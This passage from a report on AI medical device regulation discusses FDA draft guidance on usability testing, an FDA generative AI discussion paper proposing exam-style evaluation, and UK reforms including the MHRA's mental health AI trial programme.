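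In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI in medical devices. Design Science's *Impact of the New FDA Guidance (December 2025)* interprets it as calling for usability evaluations of all AI-enabled devices, because users could misinterpret the output. These evaluations would check whether users can find, understand and correctly apply the information. This is close to reader testing, but the guidance is a draft, and the interpretation comes from a consultancy that works on such tests.

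The FDA has also begun to consider generative AI separately, in a discussion paper published in August 2026. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. One option resembles the training of a doctor. Digital Health Insights reports that a tool would first take the equivalent of a "board exam" in five areas, including safety and communication, and then face some real-world testing. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the evaluation would cover the final product that people use.

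This would nearly combine both kinds of evidence, but it might not involve lay readers. Experts could grade the communication part of the exam, as they already do with rubrics, and the real-world testing could measure diagnoses instead of what patients understood. The FDA does seem aware that patients need more protection. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that tools for patients may need tighter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise errors. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

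The UK is also revising how it regulates AI in healthcare. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on the subject. In November the country's medicines regulator announced a trial programme to explore how to evaluate the safety of digital mental health tools (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). The programme could be an early chance to test what patients understand, since a person in distress may read a reply very differently from the clinician who approved it.
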